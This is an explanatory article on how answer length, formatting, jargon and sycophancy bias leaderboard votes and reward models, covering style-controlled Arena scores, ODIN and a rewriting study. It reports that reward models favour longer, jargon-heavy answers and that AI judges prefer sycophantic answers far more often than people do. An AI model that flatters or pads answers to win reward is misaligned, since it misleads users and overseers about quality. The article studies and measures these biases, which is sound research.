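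GPT-4 judged that reinforcement learning with the quality score gave better results for a given answer length than with an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a penalty for each token from an ordinary reward helped less. Eight college students compared answers from models matched for average length, on 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and preferred answers from the models trained with the quality score. The students were instructed to value brevity, which may have contributed to this preference.

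*ODIN* was tested only on length, and it requires a feature that software can measure. Like style control, it adjusts for length regardless of why length is linked to human choices.

### Answers altered in one respect

Experiments can separate a feature's effect from the effects of everything that comes with it, which regressions on existing answers can't do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain traces of GPT-4o's rewriting.

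Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Most were paid online workers, but the researchers judged the vague answers because those questions needed specialist knowledge. The study also covered four reward models and three general models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for human majorities, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. But for lists, reward models preferred the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The models acting as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

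The researchers then checked whether these preferences came from the four reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A small imbalance in the training data may therefore have become a larger preference in the reward models, but the researchers didn't retrain them on balanced data to confirm this.

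Disagreement with a majority of three is an imprecise measure. The researchers count agreement as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote, so people voting at random would score between about 71% and 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People did tend to vote against the longer answers, but many of the individual verdicts must be close to chance. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would still disagree with the majority on a third of pairs.

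To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to only the rejected answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with some ordinary Arena data mixed in for lists and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

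| Feature | How often reward models prefer the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

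Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was clear only for vagueness and jargon. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Training on altered examples for length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results.

The added examples always put the feature in the rejected answer, so they associate it with low quality, just as the original data may have associated it with high quality. This works for jargon, which people disliked in these answers, but it moved the reward models away from human preferences on lists, which people liked. Adding the feature to chosen and rejected answers equally often would teach a reward model to ignore it, which would still be wrong for lists. Developers need to know what people think of the feature before using altered examples.

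### When the longer answer is better

One objection to all these adjustments is that style is part of what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot to make fun of them wants a harsh reply, and Arena suggests that such requests explain why very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Length is harder to judge, because a longer answer may say more. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning problem, for example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

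Adjusting scores for length can remove credit for useful content. As a simplified example, suppose readers care only about useful content, and half the variation in length among each model's answers comes from useful content and half from padding. A regression will then attribute half a unit of score to each extra unit of length. If a model adds one unit of useful content to every answer, readers raise its score by one unit and the adjustment subtracts half a unit. The adjustment also subtracts half a unit for each unit of padding, even though readers gave the padding no credit.

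Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone. Versions of Claude with extended thinking are slower, but they also did better on difficult prompts, so the control may have removed some of the effect of better reasoning.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that the same happens with length. When GPT-4o was told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, people usually preferred the shorter version. Longer answers had an advantage in the Arena votes, however, so part of that advantage probably comes from what the extra words say. This is only suggestive, because the two groups judged different questions and answers.

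Defenders of adjustment can reply that analysts can measure content too, as Hou and colleagues did, so that length no longer has to stand in for completeness. But their measure also counts an irrelevant paragraph or a false claim as content that the other answer lacks. Randomised rewriting gives cleaner evidence, which is why LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting. However, even a careful rewrite can't make an answer much longer without adding or repeating something.

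Neither reply covers features that people want for their own sake. In the rewriting experiment, human majorities preferred the more structured version about nine times out of ten. A reward model with no preference for structure would mispredict many of those choices. Developers may still discourage lists because they want their model to write differently, but doing so wouldn't correct an error in the labels.

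### What an adjusted score means

An adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same measured style. The adjustment assumes that a given style difference has the same effect on every prompt, so a list counts equally in a recipe and in a condolence message. The result also depends on which style features the analysts include. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

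The unadjusted score is a better guide than the adjusted one to which model people will prefer in use, since they will read its answers at their usual length and in their usual format. The adjusted score doesn't measure correctness. A large gap between the two scores shows that a model's success is closely tied to its style. Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th could mean that voters liked long, heavily formatted answers, that they mistook them for better ones, or that the extra text was useful. Finding out which would require reading the answers, or rewriting them and asking people again.
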